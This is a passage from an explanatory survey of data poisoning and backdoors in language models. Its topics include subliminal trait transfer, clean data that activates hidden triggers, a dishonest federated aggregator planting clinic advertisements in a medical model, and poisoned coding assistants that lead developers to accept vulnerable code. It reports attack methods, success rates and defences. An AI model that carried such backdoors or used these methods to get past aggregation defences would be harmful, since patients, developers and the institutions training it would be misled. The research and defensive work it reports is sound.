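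In the basic experiment, the researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A person checking the lists would find only numbers. After the researchers fine-tuned a student model on them, it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describes the same effect for teachers with broadly harmful behaviour.

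Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and the student come from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows why a common origin could matter. Its number lists depend on the sum w₁ + w₂, and its tendency to name owls depends on w₂ alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its w₂ to 1, which also shifts its number lists by 1.

The student's weights start at 0 and must add up to 1 for it to copy the lists. Both weights affect the lists equally, so training changes them equally and the student ends with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. It now has half of the teacher's tendency to name owls, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model with a different origin, the number lists might depend on w₁ and a third weight, w₃. The student would then learn the lists without changing w₂, so its answers about animals would stay the same.

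In some of the experiments, the teacher was the student's own base model with an added instruction to love owls, so the two had identical weights. How traits pass from teacher to student remains unclear, according to a summary by Nature Asia, and the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. These experiments therefore don't show that a complicated falsehood, such as a wrong dose for a particular drug, would pass between models in the same way.

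Later work has reproduced the effect but narrowed its scope. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, and that another group then found it in Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the strongest results are hard to explain. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to training adapters with LoRA.

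Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides of that claim in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a teacher model to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers, and checked whether a student model trained on those lists began to answer in German. Gemma 3 4B learned to do so with adapters of every size they tried, and also when they trained all its weights. In most runs that trained all the weights, however, it stopped doing so as training continued. The effect also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. An adapter-trained student learned the trait with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, but never with SGD, a simpler one.

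Mixing in data from another source can also stop the transfer. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the student's data came from a teacher without it. They also cite work from 2026 in which students picked up learned skills and backdoors through subliminal learning, so the effect extends beyond favourite animals.

The requirement of a common base is easier to meet on a model hub. So many models on Hugging Face share a parent that developers who build on a popular base may well train on text from another model built on it. Laufer and colleagues' family trees follow the weights, so they would not show inheritance through training text.

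### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clarke and colleagues also showed that adding clean data can bring out a trait rather than dilute it. They put a particular first name in every request that the German-instructed teacher answered. A student model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of the teacher's number lists never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written in reply to requests with other names or none. This student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name from the teacher's requests, and never otherwise.

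Longer training does not explain the change. The student still gave no German answers when it was trained for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. When it was trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

The same thing happened in several other experiments. In one, the poisoned examples used names for birds that went out of use after the 19th century, and the model began to answer general questions as if it lived in that period. In another, the examples showed a model gaming the criteria used to grade its work, and the researchers counted how often the trained model's answers to other questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. In a third, a small image classifier learned from handwritten digits with a white patch and the wrong label. The table shows how often the unwanted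 behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Model and behaviour | Poisoned data only | Clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier, wrong digit | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in misaligned answers is the smallest, but the closest to real harm. Without this training, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instructions, so a safety test of the poisoned data alone would have found almost nothing. The increase also didn't come from adding training examples, since the total stayed at 970 and only the poisoned share changed.

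Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the kind of task always occur together, so training can link the unwanted behaviour to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't go with the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger is

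L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. L also stays low if there are too few poisoned examples. With only 50, c/nₚ is 30, and no amount of clean data can raise L above about 3%. These numbers resemble the German results, but they don't test the explanation, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.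 The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B, in one run, answered in German 74.0% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists and nothing else.

The experiments agree with the formula about unrelated data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. The results for misaligned answers were less clear. Their rate was 9.7% with one collection of general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for poison alone and 15.7% for closely matched data.

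In all these experiments, the model learned from clean and poisoned data in the same training run. The results therefore apply to a developer who gets part of a fine-tuning dataset from someone else. The supplied examples might pass an inspection and a trial run, then produce a backdoor once the developer combines them with its own examples of the same task. Such a developer would learn more from testing the fine-tuned model than from testing each dataset. The experiments don't show that fine-tuning an already trained model on clean data will activate a dormant backdoor.

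The results also suggest a defence. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. They propose that developers remove or standardise features that identify where data came from, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing it with other data. They have not tested this as a defence, and it would fail if the trigger were part of content the developer needed to keep.

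### Shared adapters and merged models

An adapter can carry a backdoor by itself. Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger in Gemma 3 4B by training LoRA adapters of three sizes, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time with each, compared with 96.9% when they trained the whole model. A clean model would have given the attacker's chosen topic for 25% of articles anyway. The adapters lowered normal accuracy from 91.7% to about 90%.

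A company that discovers a poisoned adapter can unload it and return to the original weights, which the adapter never changed. But if the base model is poisoned, training a clean adapter also leaves the backdoored weights unchanged. This may be why the attack on the airline agent still succeeded every time after clean adapter training.

Some developers merge models by averaging their weights, which dilutes an alteration without necessarily removing it. In the toy moon-landing example, the moon key gave (1, 0), for Armstrong, before the edit and (0, 1), for Gagarin, after it. Averaging the original and edited matrices gives (0.5, 0.5), a tie. Averaging the edited matrix with four clean ones gives (0.8, 0.2), which clearly favors Armstrong.

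This arithmetic is exact for a single matrix but only a rough guide to a whole network, where a small change can have a large effect in later layers. It also assumes that the other models are clean. If three of the five descend from the same poisoned base and still contain the edit, the average is (0.4, 0.6), and the merged model outputs "Gagarin".

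## A tampered model trained jointly by many institutions

Merging averages finished models once, while federated learning averages models in every round of training. Hospitals, banks and other organisations that can't pool their records use it to train one model together through a central server, the aggregator. The records stay private, but nobody sees all the data the model learned from.

### One round of federated averaging

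The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The aggregator sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a few steps.
3. Each participant sends back an update, the difference between its new weights and those it received.
4. The aggregator averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

With K participants, the new model is

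Θ(t + 1) = Θ(t) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / K

where Θ(t) stands for the weights in round t and each Δ for one participant's update. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data. Every participant receives the same Θ(t + 1) and starts the next round from it, so a hospital with spotless records gets the same tampering as the hospital that introduced it.

Suppose ten participants send updates for a single weight. Nine honest ones send +0.1. The tenth, an attacker, wants to change the weight by −1. Averaging divides each update by the number of participants, so the attacker multiplies the change by ten and sends −10. The average is (0.9 − 10) / 10 = −0.91, which reverses the direction the other nine chose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this single-participant attack in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018).

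The median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, stays at +0.1. An aggregator that uses the median for every weight can therefore ignore one extreme value. Other robust rules drop the highest and lowest values before averaging (the trimmed mean) or shrink any update that exceeds a size limit.

A well-disguised update is harder to stop. Honest updates vary because the participants hold different data. Suppose the nine honest values run from 0.02 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02, and the attacker sends 0.03, which falls within that range. Without the attacker, the average and the median would both be 0.1.

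| Rule | Honest updates all 0.1, attacker sends −10 | Honest updates from 0.02 to 0.18, attacker sends 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.91 | 0.093 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Average with a size limit of 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.093 |

In the second case, the median moves slightly more than the plain average. Any value below 0.08, even −10, would give the same median of 0.09, so the attacker can send an ordinary-looking value and shift the median just as far. More attackers can move the median further. If six honest participants send values from 0.05 to 0.15 in equal steps and four attackers all send 0.05, the median drops from 0.1 to 0.06. A real update contains millions of numbers, and small shifts in many of them can add up over the rounds.

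An aggregator with some clean data of its own can also use FLTrust. Under this rule, the aggregator computes its own update from the clean data and gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested this with ten participants who trained the last layer of a small model to recognise sketches. Under plain averaging, a backdoor worked 21.9% of the time when three participants were malicious and 31.3% when five were. FLTrust cut these rates to 1.8% and 4.0%, without a measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. It gave no protection when all ten were malicious.

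### An aggregator that recommends a clinic

Robust aggregation rules don't help if the aggregator is dishonest, because it can apply any rule correctly and then alter the result. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a scenario in which several institutions jointly fine-tune a model that answers medical questions, and the company running the aggregator colludes with an advertiser. When a patient asks for a clinic suggestion, the model answers the medical question and also recommends the advertiser's clinic. It answers other questions normally.

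The aggregator has none of the participants' data, which turned out to matter. The researchers first compared texts that the aggregator could use to fine-tune the joint model before release. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on one medical dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

| Text used for the poisoning | Attack success | Quality of ordinary answers |
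|---|---|---|
| None (clean control) | – | 7.69 |
| Questions and answers invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical questions and answers | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Imitations based on the participants' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The last row shows the actual attack. The aggregator can recover some words of the training text from the updates. Another language model then uses those words to write similar questions and answers, some of which include the advertisement. The imitations don't have to match any real patient's question. The aggregator poisons the model only once, after the final round, because further rounds of honest training would probably weaken the backdoor.

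Zhu and colleagues tested four base models with seven or eight billion weights, usually with four participants, on medical, mental-health and legal questions. They describe the attack success rate as nearly 100%, which fits Llama better than Qwen3. With full fine-tuning, Llama recommended what the attacker wanted in 95% to 100% of the triggered answers. Qwen3 did so in 80% to 100% of the medical answers but only 75% to 78% of the mental-health and legal ones. Poisoning Qwen3 with the participants' real data instead of imitations gave rates of just 72% on mental-health questions and 70% on legal ones, so the use of imitations does not explain Qwen3's lower rates. Rewording the request for a recommendation lowered Llama's rate from 95% to 92% on one medical dataset and from 100% to 90% on mental-health questions.

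The drop in ordinary quality from 7.69 to 7.41 is small, and on the other three datasets in the main Llama test the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the clean one. The researchers suggest that it learned a more polished style from the imitations, which were written by a capable language model. Answers containing the advertisement did get lower grades. On the medical dataset in the table, they averaged 6.02 and lost the most on the score for bias.

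Patients set off the backdoor themselves when they ask for a clinic, and they do so while choosing where to go. In the product formula, this raises the share of queries that set off the backdoor and probably also the chance that the user acts on the answer. It also makes the backdoor easier to find than one with an obscure trigger, because anyone who asks for several recommendations may notice that the same clinic keeps coming up.

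The participants have some defences, such as checking whether the final change to the model is unusually large. Zhu and colleagues compared its size with that of changes in earlier rounds, using the first and last five layers. The poisoned change was 2.9 times the average on the medical dataset and 2.4 times on the mental-health one. An aggregator that expected this check could try to keep its change smaller.

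Further training by the participants worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned medical model on a participant's clean data, using five question-and-answer pairs per step.

| Steps of clean fine-tuning | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

A hundred steps use 500 pairs, a fifth of each participant's 2,500. The agent backdoors described earlier survived thousands of clean examples. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to their trigger, which is an ordinary request rather than a rare word, so training on normal questions also affects how the model responds to it. They tested this on one model and one dataset, against an attacker who had not tried to make the backdoor last. A hospital that uses the joint model without further training is exposed to the full 95%.

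The attack added about 90 minutes of computing in a representative run. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest aggregator often has simpler options, such as editing the weights directly, or changing the model's instructions if it also runs the finished service. They worked offline with public datasets and didn't test any real service.

### Honest participants with contaminated data

A joint model can also acquire a backdoor even when the aggregator and every participant are honest. Organisations often fine-tune language models on conversations with users or on data from outside suppliers, and a stranger can plant poisoned examples in either. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) simulated this with ten participants who trained adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on general-knowledge questions.

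When 10% of every participant's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to almost 100% of the time. At 2%, it worked more than 70% of the time. When only one participant had poisoned data, at the 10% level, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time, and with four such participants it worked a little over 60% of the time. Assuming every participant held the same amount of data, those four had poisoned 4% of the total, so poisoning 2% of everyone's data was at least as effective with half as much poison.

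Taking the median of participants' updates removes a change made by one participant but keeps a change spread evenly across all of them. Suppose a backdoor requires raising a certain weight, and training on clean data leaves that weight unchanged. If one of ten participants raises it by 0.1 and the other nine don't change it, the average change is 0.01 but the median is 0. If all ten raise it by 0.01, the average and the median are both 0.01, because no participant's update differs from the rest.

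Zhao, Hu and Liu measured the strength of the shared push by splitting the average update u into a part s that points in the backdoor's direction and a remainder:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖s‖² / ‖u − s‖²

The bars stand for the length of each part. The ratio rose quickly early in training, peaked and then declined. Once a model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples no longer change it much, and the affected participants' updates look like everyone else's. An aggregator that starts inspecting updates late could therefore miss a backdoor that is already there. It also couldn't calculate this ratio in practice, because the researchers found the backdoor's direction by comparing affected participants with clean ones, and an aggregator wouldn't know which were which.

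The robust rules Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success near zero when fewer than half of the participants were affected. Krum selects updates that lie close to their neighbours, and FreqFed analyses updates by frequency. Both became ineffective once affected participants were in the majority.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, searches for poison in the training data instead of the updates. Each participant calculates how every training example would change the model. Poisoned examples all teach the same false link, so they change the model in similar ways, and a program can group them. A participant can't always tell which group is poisoned, particularly if poison makes up most of its data, so each participant sends the aggregator a numerical summary of its largest group. The aggregator can compare these summaries to work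 out which groups are clean, and the participants remove the rest before training begins.

This cooperation seems to make the defense more effective. Participants who searched their own data separately with an earlier method, GraCeFul, found between 47% and 79% of the poisoned examples, and in the worst case the backdoor still worked 92% of the time. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero on four datasets.

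The result depends on an honest aggregator, honest participants who all follow the procedure, and data that is mostly clean overall. ProtegoFed would not stop the clinic advertisement, which enters after training, or a participant who sends a false summary. The researchers propose combining it with a filter for malicious updates.

### Updates that agree too closely

Most such filters look for updates that differ from the rest. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, look instead for updates that agree too much. Hospitals with different patients push a model in somewhat different directions, whereas attackers who plant the same backdoor push it in much the same direction. FedGraph measures the similarity of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them:

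similarity = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

It links any two participants whose similarity exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant by its number of links and its position in the resulting network, and leaves out any that a clustering program marks as outliers.

In the main tests, four of ten participants were malicious and poisoned half of their data. On a task where the trigger made Llama 2 insult the user, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious participants and wrongly excluded 2.33% of the honest ones. FreqFed caught about 23% and wrongly excluded about half of the honest participants. Excluding that many honest updates can strengthen a backdoor, since the attackers' updates then make up more of the average.

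Chen, Xu and colleagues report that FedGraph consistently brought the attack success rate below 10%, but in their own results the rate remained between 29% and 50% when the attack made a model misjudge the tone of film reviews. This may be less of a failure than it appears, because the trigger no longer had much effect. The models gave the attacker's answer at a similar rate without it. With only two possible answers, a poor classifier will often give the attacker's by accident.

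A lone attacker is harder to catch because nobody else sends a similar update. FedGraph caught a single malicious participant only 30% to 40% of the time. But the attack was also weak, with a mean success rate of about 10% even under plain averaging. When the attackers doubled the size of their updates to compensate, the joint model broke down and repeated the trigger words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method of multiplying an update therefore seems to transfer poorly to large language models, at least in this setup.

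The results of these experiments call for caution because the models had high perplexity (lower is better). It was about 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with plain averaging and the older defences. A working model of this size would normally score far below either figure on ordinary text, so either the models wrote poorly or the measure didn't suit the task.

The results for FreqFed also conflict. In the experiments with contaminated data, it stopped nearly every attack on a minority of participants, but here it missed most attackers. The two tests differed in the share of poison, the triggers and how evenly the participants' data was divided, any of which could matter. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that weak tests are common in this field. Of the 50 papers it surveyed on defences for federated learning, about 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten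 digits on which models are naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

### Privacy and inspection

FedGraph, Krum and the median all require the aggregator to see each participant's update. Participants have good reason to hide their updates, which can reveal private data. In the sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis used one update to recover every category of drawing in a participant's small private batch.

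Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but lets the aggregator calculate their sum. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose an honest hospital's update is 0.1, an attacker's is −10, and their secret number is 7. The hospital sends 7.1 and the attacker sends −17. The sum is −9.9, the same as without the secret, but the aggregator can't work out either update from the number it received. So it can't take a median of the updates or compare their directions, and if it notices that the sum is strange, it can't tell which participant caused it.

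Hiding individual updates improved privacy in the sketch experiment. When Perifanis and Pavlidis had only the average from five or ten participants, their estimates of how many drawings of each category the private data contained were less accurate than an uninformed guess. But hiding the updates did not stop Zhu and colleagues' dishonest aggregator, which needed only a rough idea of the subject matter and still achieved 98% to 100% success with Llama using combined updates. In that case, secure aggregation would have kept an honest aggregator from inspecting each participant's update without protecting participants from a dishonest one.

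Participants could also hide their data by adding random noise to their updates. When Zhu and colleagues added as much noise as the training could tolerate, the quality score of the clean medical model fell from 7.69 to 3.69, and the attack on the noisy model still worked every time. Cryptographic protocols address the attack more directly by letting participants check whether the aggregator added up the updates correctly, but they still require a lot of computing resources for models with billions of weights.

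The available software supports privacy more often than robust rules. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning. Seven offer secure aggregation, but only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer a robust rule such as Krum.

### How much influence attackers have in practice

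Platforms may have little reason to offer more if attacks are unlikely to work. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that real deployments leave attackers far less influence than most research assumes. Studies of leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach that share.

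The researchers tested shares of malicious participants that they considered realistic for systems with thousands to billions of participants. Under plain averaging, a joint model's accuracy at recognising handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants trained on poisoned data. It fell to 73.4%, a loss that many companies would not accept, when 0.01% sent manipulated updates. Robust rules for combining updates nearly eliminated the damage. Even with 1% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, and a simple limit on the size of updates protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

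Shejwalkar and colleagues found poisoned data completely ineffective against models trained jointly by up to about 100 institutions, even when the institutions' updates were simply averaged. They also consider manipulated updates unlikely in this setting, because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software.

All of these results concern untargeted poisoning, which aims to make a model less accurate on every kind of input. Backdoors barely affect accuracy, so we can learn little about them from evidence that accuracy holds up. The argument from contracts also has gaps, because a contract between hospitals doesn't bind a stranger who plants text in the data they collect, and in the clinic scenario the cheat is the company that the hospitals hired.

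Chen, Zhao and colleagues extend the sceptical case to backdoors. Many studies let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round, whereas a large system picks its participants at random. If it picks 10 of 100 each time, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. A particular participant has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row. When the researchers repeated published attacks under practical limits, the results varied more between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks that had looked strong failed or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

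This is good evidence that someone who controls a few phones can't do much to a keyboard model. It applies less well to ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because there is no random selection to keep an attacker out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also focus on networks of many devices. For small groups of institutions, the experiments suggest that one dishonest participant may struggle to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Contamination spread over many participants, or a dishonest aggregator, is a more serious threat.

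### Estimates for health care

Nobody has documented such an attack, so the number of patients one could affect can only be estimated. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 published studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks. They state that the scenarios are projections, and that the numbers of institutions and the delays rest partly on expert judgement.

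In one scenario, an attacker controls one of 20 to 50 institutions that jointly train a model to classify tissue samples. The attacker sends poisoned updates, and the model begins to misclassify rare cancers at every institution. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovering the attack would take more than a year. Rare cancers produce few cases at any one hospital, and privacy rules limit how far the hospitals can examine one another's data and updates.

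In another scenario, a vendor sells a medical model that someone poisoned during training, and 50 to 200 institutions adapt it for their own use. The researchers again expect detection to take more than a year, since each hospital would see only a fraction of the errors and might blame its own adaptation. They rate their confidence in both scenarios as medium, meaning the evidence comes from similar attacks in other fields.

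They estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, across all kinds of medical AI. The product formula gives the number of wrong decisions per day, so the total is that number multiplied by the days before detection. At 240 a day, as in the earlier hypothetical case, users would make about 44,000 wrong decisions in six months and 88,000 in a year.

The joint-training scenario may be too favourable to the attacker. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could need only 250 poisoned samples among the 20,000 held by one of 50 institutions, or 0.025% of all the training data. In Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiment, an attack by one of ten participants, with 10% of its data poisoned, achieved almost nothing. That experiment used language models, while the scenario involves an image model, and an attacker who manipulates the updates directly can do more than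 one who only supplies bad data. Still, the number of samples that works when one developer trains a model on all the data may not work when a program averages the updates of 50 institutions.

According to Abtahi and colleagues, privacy law slows detection mainly because many hospitals fear breaking it. American health privacy rules and the European Union's data protection regulation both allow some analysis for security purposes, but these hospitals still avoid searching for patterns across identifiable patient records. The researchers propose comparing the answers of several different models (see the section on scanning), but have not tested this in clinical use.

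Abtahi and colleagues are also concerned about the European Health Data Space, a planned system for using health data across the EU's 27 member states, home to about 450 million people. They project that attackers who compromised the systems of three to five states could poison jointly trained models, and that discovery could take an extra 12 to 24 months. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the rules that put the system into operation. The researchers want those rules to require robust aggregation, tests with simulated attacks and security certification for vendors.

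## Developers working with a poisoned coding assistant

Unlike the fixed rule in the capital game, a person who reads a poisoned model's output can reject it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested whether professional software developers do so. They gave developers a coding assistant that ran on a poisoned model, then checked the finished programs. Ten of the developers had the assistant write code for them, and each flaw it suggested ended up in the programs of seven to nine of them.

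### What developers expected of their tools

The researchers first surveyed 238 people. About nine in ten were students, though 83% of all respondents had worked as paid programmers. The survey covered code completion, which suggests the next piece of code as a developer types, and code generation, which writes a whole passage from a description in ordinary English.

About half of respondents said they often or always trusted suggestions from code completion, compared with 12% for code generation. They mostly judged both tools by whether the code worked, and only three people gave security as a reason for distrust. In a follow-up by email, 92% of those who replied were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. Although 82% of respondents reported some experience of computer security, only 8% found the flaws in both of two short code samples.

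### Three tasks in the laboratory

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Ten used a code generation assistant, ten used a code completion assistant and ten had no assistant. Both assistants used CodeGen, a model with 6.1 billion weights that the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers did not tell the developers that the model was poisoned. The triggers were terms that anyone doing the tasks would naturally use, so the developers supplied them unknowingly.

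The first task was to encrypt social security numbers before storing them. The assistant's suggestions contained two flaws. One was a fixed key written into the program, which lets anyone who can read the code decrypt the numbers. The other was a weak encryption mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output and so reveals patterns in the data.

The second task was to look up students in a database by their main subject. The suggested code put the user's text directly into the database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a subject, an attack called SQL injection. The third task was to find the internet address behind a domain name, and the suggested code could let an attacker run commands on the computer itself.

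The table shows how many developers left each flaw in their finished code, with the number who got it from the poisoned suggestion in brackets. One developer without a tool failed to complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
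| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

With code generation, 70% to 100% of the results were vulnerable, depending on the flaw, and developers accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases. With code completion, 30% to 80% were vulnerable, and developers accepted the poisoned code in 30% to 40% of cases.

In the database task, the poison changed the source of the flaw but not how often it occurred. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the same kind of vulnerable query. The tenth told the researchers that their query had become secure by accident while they were fixing errors.

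The safer results in the other two tasks also had little to do with vigilance. Eight developers without a tool avoided command injection because they left a safe default setting in place, without thinking about the option to change it. In the encryption task, four of them found the same web page, which had a secure example, and two more followed the library's official recommendation. An assistant that supplies the first draft replaces these web pages and defaults, so a developer whose assistant has been poisoned loses protection they may not have known they had.

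Completion did less damage partly because most developers in the completion group began by searching the web. Five copied and pasted code they found, which didn't trigger the assistant's suggestions, and three typed out code from a web page and ignored the suggestions. The group did not examine the poisoned code more carefully than the generation group did. Some never saw it, so the 30% to 40% acceptance rate probably understates how readily they would have used it.

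### What groups of ten can establish

Groups this small can reveal only large differences. If seven of ten developers keep a flaw, the true rate among similar developers could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the assistant made no difference. For the gap between developers who used the generation tool and those who used no tool, the probability is about 0.5% for the weak encryption mode, 1% for the fixed key and 7% for command injection. The same comparison for the completion tool gives a probability above 15% for every flaw. The study is therefore good evidence that the generation tool made encryption less secure, weaker evidence that it increased command injection, and inconclusive about the completion tool.

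Oh and colleagues report a much stronger overall result, with a probability below 0.05% that the differences between the three groups arose by chance. Pooling all 118 outcomes in the table as if each came from a different person reproduces their figure. But one hurried developer can produce four flaws, so the outcomes are not independent. If we count people instead, seven of the ten developers using code generation ended up with all four flaws, compared with one of the ten without a tool. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

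A bigger problem is that no group used an unpoisoned copy of the same assistant, so the study can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of having an assistant. Ordinary assistants also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, were vulnerable.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute for a comparison with a clean assistant. In the study, 44 professional developers completed one Java task with an unpoisoned Copilot and another without any AI tool. Copilot made the code more likely to work but did not significantly improve its security. If a clean assistant leaves security roughly unchanged, the poison explains most of the extra flaws in the generation group. But the paper also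 cites an experiment in which 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with a clean assistant, so using any assistant may account for some of those flaws.

The product formula includes the chance that the user acts on an error, which the earlier hypothetical case put at 30%. At the 70% to 90% found for code generation, the same 800 false answers a day would lead to 560 to 720 wrong decisions instead of 240. This rate may be too high, because the developers in the laboratory had limited time and were working on software that nobody would use. Oh and colleagues tried to offset this by asking them to imagine they were responsible for a real application.

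### Whether security experience helped

Four developers in each group worked in cybersecurity. In the two groups with an assistant, the eight experts left 25 of a possible 32 flaws in their code (78%), while the other twelve developers left 33 of 48 (69%). The experts did somewhat better than the others with code generation and worse with code completion. With only four experts per group, neither difference means much, but the study shows no sign that expertise reliably protected developers.

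In interviews, most of the experts said they already knew about the security problems the tasks raised but had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. One had chosen a secure encryption mode, but accepted the completion tool's suggestion of ECB, an insecure mode, while trying to fix an unrelated error. Developers with fewer years of programming experience appeared to write slightly safer code, but the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between experience and security.

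Three developers in the generation group avoided some of the flaws, but all three still ended up with two. One solved the third task without the assistant, after noticing during the previous task that starting with its suggestion kept her from considering other solutions. Another, a security expert, wrote a safe database query, filtered out dangerous characters in the third task, and repeatedly asked the assistant for more secure code. The third rejected two suggestions because he doubted they would work. He said he would have used them if he had known the tool was reliable, so a better assistant might have left him with no protection against the flaws.

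Warning developers that security matters may not be enough. Mousavi and colleagues told their 44 participants in advance that they would assess the code for security as well as correctness, yet only two explicitly considered security in their requests to Copilot. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer assistant and a different form of tampering in *Beware EviLLM*. They altered either the standing instructions in a user's ChatGPT account or the code passing through the user's browser, without changing the model's weights. Participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity, but seven of eight missed the flaws introduced through the account, and 10 of 13 missed those introduced through the browser. Afterwards, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered such an attack.

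### A cheaper attack on newer models

Oh and colleagues spent about 28 hours poisoning CodeGen on four graphics processors. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported a much quicker attack by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, which makes software for finding flaws in code. She fine-tuned an open-weight model with ten poisoned examples, and it then reliably produced code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

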